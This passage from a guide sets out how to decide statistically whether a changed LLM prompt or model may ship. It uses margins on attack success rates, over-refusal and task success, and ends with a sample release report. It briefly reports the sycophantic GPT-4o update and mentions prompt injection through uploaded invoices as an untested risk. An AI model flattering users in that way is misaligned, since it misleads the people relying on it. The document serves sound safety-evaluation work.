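| Worst-case task performance | Under each perturbation, the upper bound on the loss is below the margin. | 3 points |
| Over-refusal | The upper bound on the rise in refused look-alikes is below the margin. | 2 points |

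The change has to meet every condition. *The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly retrains a model and releases a new version only if it passes four checks. An unmeasured check counts as failed, so a team can't get a version released by skipping an awkward test.

Requiring every condition to hold also removes the need for a Bonferroni correction. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a harmful change can pass only if the test of the measure it harms wrongly passes it, which happens at most 5% of the time, however many other measures there are. But good changes fail more often as conditions are added. If a team has enough prompts to give a good change an 80% chance of meeting each of six independent conditions, it needs nearly twice as many for an 80% chance of meeting all six.

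A single average would need fewer prompts but could hide a severe problem. Suppose 360 of 400 attacks aim at minor harm and 40 at critical harm. If successes fall from 36 to 30 in the minor category and rise from zero to four in the critical one, the overall ASR falls from 9% to 8.5%. A team relying on that average would ship a prompt that leaks customers' data in a tenth of critical attacks. Forty prompts are also too few to show that the critical category meets a 0.5% ceiling, which takes about 600 prompts without a successful attack.

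### Why some new failures are acceptable

Hardly any system could pass a rule that allows no new failures. In the earlier noise-floor example, 12 verdicts changed between two runs of the same system. If about six of those are typically new successes for the attacker, an unchanged system has less than a 1% chance of showing none. A rule allowing no net regression would reject the same unchanged system about 39% of the time. The initial prompt in Han and Kim's study failed its own gate in this way.

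Singh found the same kind of variation in 1,707 published comparisons between compressed and original models. In 145 of them the two models had identical accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different questions right. A report should therefore give the number of answers that changed from right to wrong and the number that changed from wrong to right, as well as the difference in accuracy.

Critical harms are an exception, but the team should first confirm each new failure by sending the prompt that caused it to both the old and new systems, say, 50 times each. If the old system also fails occasionally, the change did not introduce the weakness, though someone should still fix it.

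### When the baseline is already unacceptable

A margin only limits how much worse the new system may be than the old one, so a change that raises the ASR from 50% to 51% could pass. The FDA guidance similarly notes that two drugs may perform alike because both work or because neither does. The team therefore also needs a ceiling on the ASR itself.

If the limit on ASR is 10% and a change lowers it from 50% to 30%, neither system meets the limit, but shipping the new one still reduces harm if the old one is already in use. The team should record the release as an exception with an end date, and consider adding a filter or withdrawing the riskiest feature in the meantime.

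### When the result is inconclusive

If the result is inconclusive, as in the 400-prompt example, the old system should stay in place by default. The team can then test on more prompts, improve the change or abandon it.

Repeated testing needs a plan, since each new attempt is another chance for a harmful change to pass. In another simulation by Zhang and colleagues, all 100 candidates were slightly worse than the permitted loss. Accepting any candidate that passed an ordinary test at the 5% level led to a harmful release in 97.5% of trials, while dividing the 5% among the candidates reduced this to 3.0%. A team that expects to need a second attempt can decide in advance to test each attempt at the 2.5% level, with fresh prompts the second time.

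Some gates send doubtful cases to human reviewers. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes one that estimates the probability that the pass rate has fallen by more than 3 points, and blocks a release when this probability reaches 80%. In simulations with 200 test items, the estimate averaged only 64% when there was a real regression, so a gate that could only block or release would have missed many regressions. Lowering the threshold for human review reduced the number of unsafe releases. Reviewers still need to see the margin, or they may approve a change because they want to ship it.

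The team should also check in advance that a candidate can pass its test. Zhang and colleagues tried their method on small models that recognise handwritten digits, and it kept the old model in every run. They had 35 to 37 test images per digit and a tolerance of 3 points. Their formula, which makes few assumptions about the data, gave a margin of error of about 41 points, so no realistic candidate could have passed.

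### A new prompt and new weights together

A team that plans to ship a new prompt with newly fine-tuned weights has to test them together. Two changes that are each within the margin can exceed it when combined, as in the invented example where the new prompt added 2 points with the original model but 9 with the tuned one.

If the combination fails, the team may want to ship only the prompt or only the weights. That makes three candidates, and the team should choose between two procedures before testing:

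- Test all three, with a third of the 5% for each. This takes about 43% more prompts but allows the team to ship any candidate that passes.
- Test them in a fixed order at the full 5%, and stop at the first failure. The team can ship any candidate that passed before then.

The fixed order works best when the least risky candidate comes first. If the combination comes first and fails, the team can't test the other candidates on those prompts.

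### When to take a new baseline

After accepting a change, the team should measure the new system again and use that result as the next baseline. The result that led to acceptance is probably slightly better than the system's true performance, because a change is more likely to be accepted when chance improves its result.

The original baseline still matters after later releases, because small losses add up. If each release is compared only with the one before it, five changes that each raise the ASR by 1.5 points could all pass a 2-point margin, yet together they raise it by 7.5 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing every release with a fixed reference or setting a limit on the total loss. A team can do both, and can also rerun the original system while its model is still available.

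Changes outside the team's control also call for a new measurement. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a frozen set of tests whenever the provider, model version, prompt template or retrieval ranking changes, or the documents behind the system change substantially. If the judge, filter or set of attacks changes, the team also needs a new baseline and should run the old system under both the old and new conditions to connect the two series of results.

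ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, says developers should treat a major update as a new model and repeat their security tests, but it doesn't define "major". It also recommends logging changes to system prompts and being able to restore a known good state. A four-word change to a prompt may not look major, so a team would be wise to run at least a short test after every change.

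### What developers have published

Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025, some testers felt that the model was slightly off, but favourable user trials persuaded the company to launch it, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version three days after the release. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle, but later concluded that "there's no such thing as a 'small' launch", as quoted in FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025). Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports that OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch.

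After its problems with Claude Code in 2026, Anthropic promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of each line by removing it. Changes that might make the model less capable will also go through a trial period and a gradual release.

Anthropic's post gives no numerical margin, but one of its cases shows that a company can measure a loss correctly and still misjudge how much loss its users will accept. In March 2026, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code. Its tests had shown slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the decision about five weeks later.

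### A one-page report

Singh recommends that every claim of equivalence include a margin, a paired test at that margin, the number of changed verdicts, the sample size needed and the result for each item. The template below adds the other information needed for a release decision. Its entries combine the 400-prompt example with invented results for the other measures.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | New system prompt for the invoice assistant. Same model, settings and filters. |
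| Reference | Old prompt, run again alongside the new one. Full configurations attached. |
| Attacker | A stranger using the public chat, with one attempt per request. |
| Margin and reason | 2 points for minor harm: at most 20 more successes per 1,000 attacked requests. Fixed before the test. |
| Noise floor | 12 of 400 verdicts changed between two runs of the old prompt. |
| ASR, minor harm | 5% before, 6.75% after. 12 new successes, 5 repaired. Upper bound on the rise: 3.4 points. **Not met.** |
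| ASR, serious harm | 0.6% before and after, on 1,000 prompts. Upper bound on the rise: 0.5 points. Met. |
| ASR, critical harm | No successes on 700 prompts, before or after. Upper bound: 0.4%. Met. |
| Task success | 81% before, 86% after. Lower bound on the gain: 2 points. Met. |
| Worst-case task performance | 72% before, 74% after. Largest upper bound on the loss under any perturbation: 1 point. Met. |
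| Over-refusal | 3% before, 3.5% after. Upper bound on the rise: 1.6 points. Met. |
| Judge | Error rates measured separately for each prompt. Corrected results attached. |
| Sample size | 400 prompts for minor harm. At least 660 needed if the true change is zero. |
| Decision | Inconclusive on minor harm, so the old prompt stays. Revise the new prompt and test it on fresh prompts. |
| Not tested | Conversations of several turns, and instructions hidden in uploaded invoices. |
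| Records | Location of the responses and verdicts, who can read them, and who approved the decision. |
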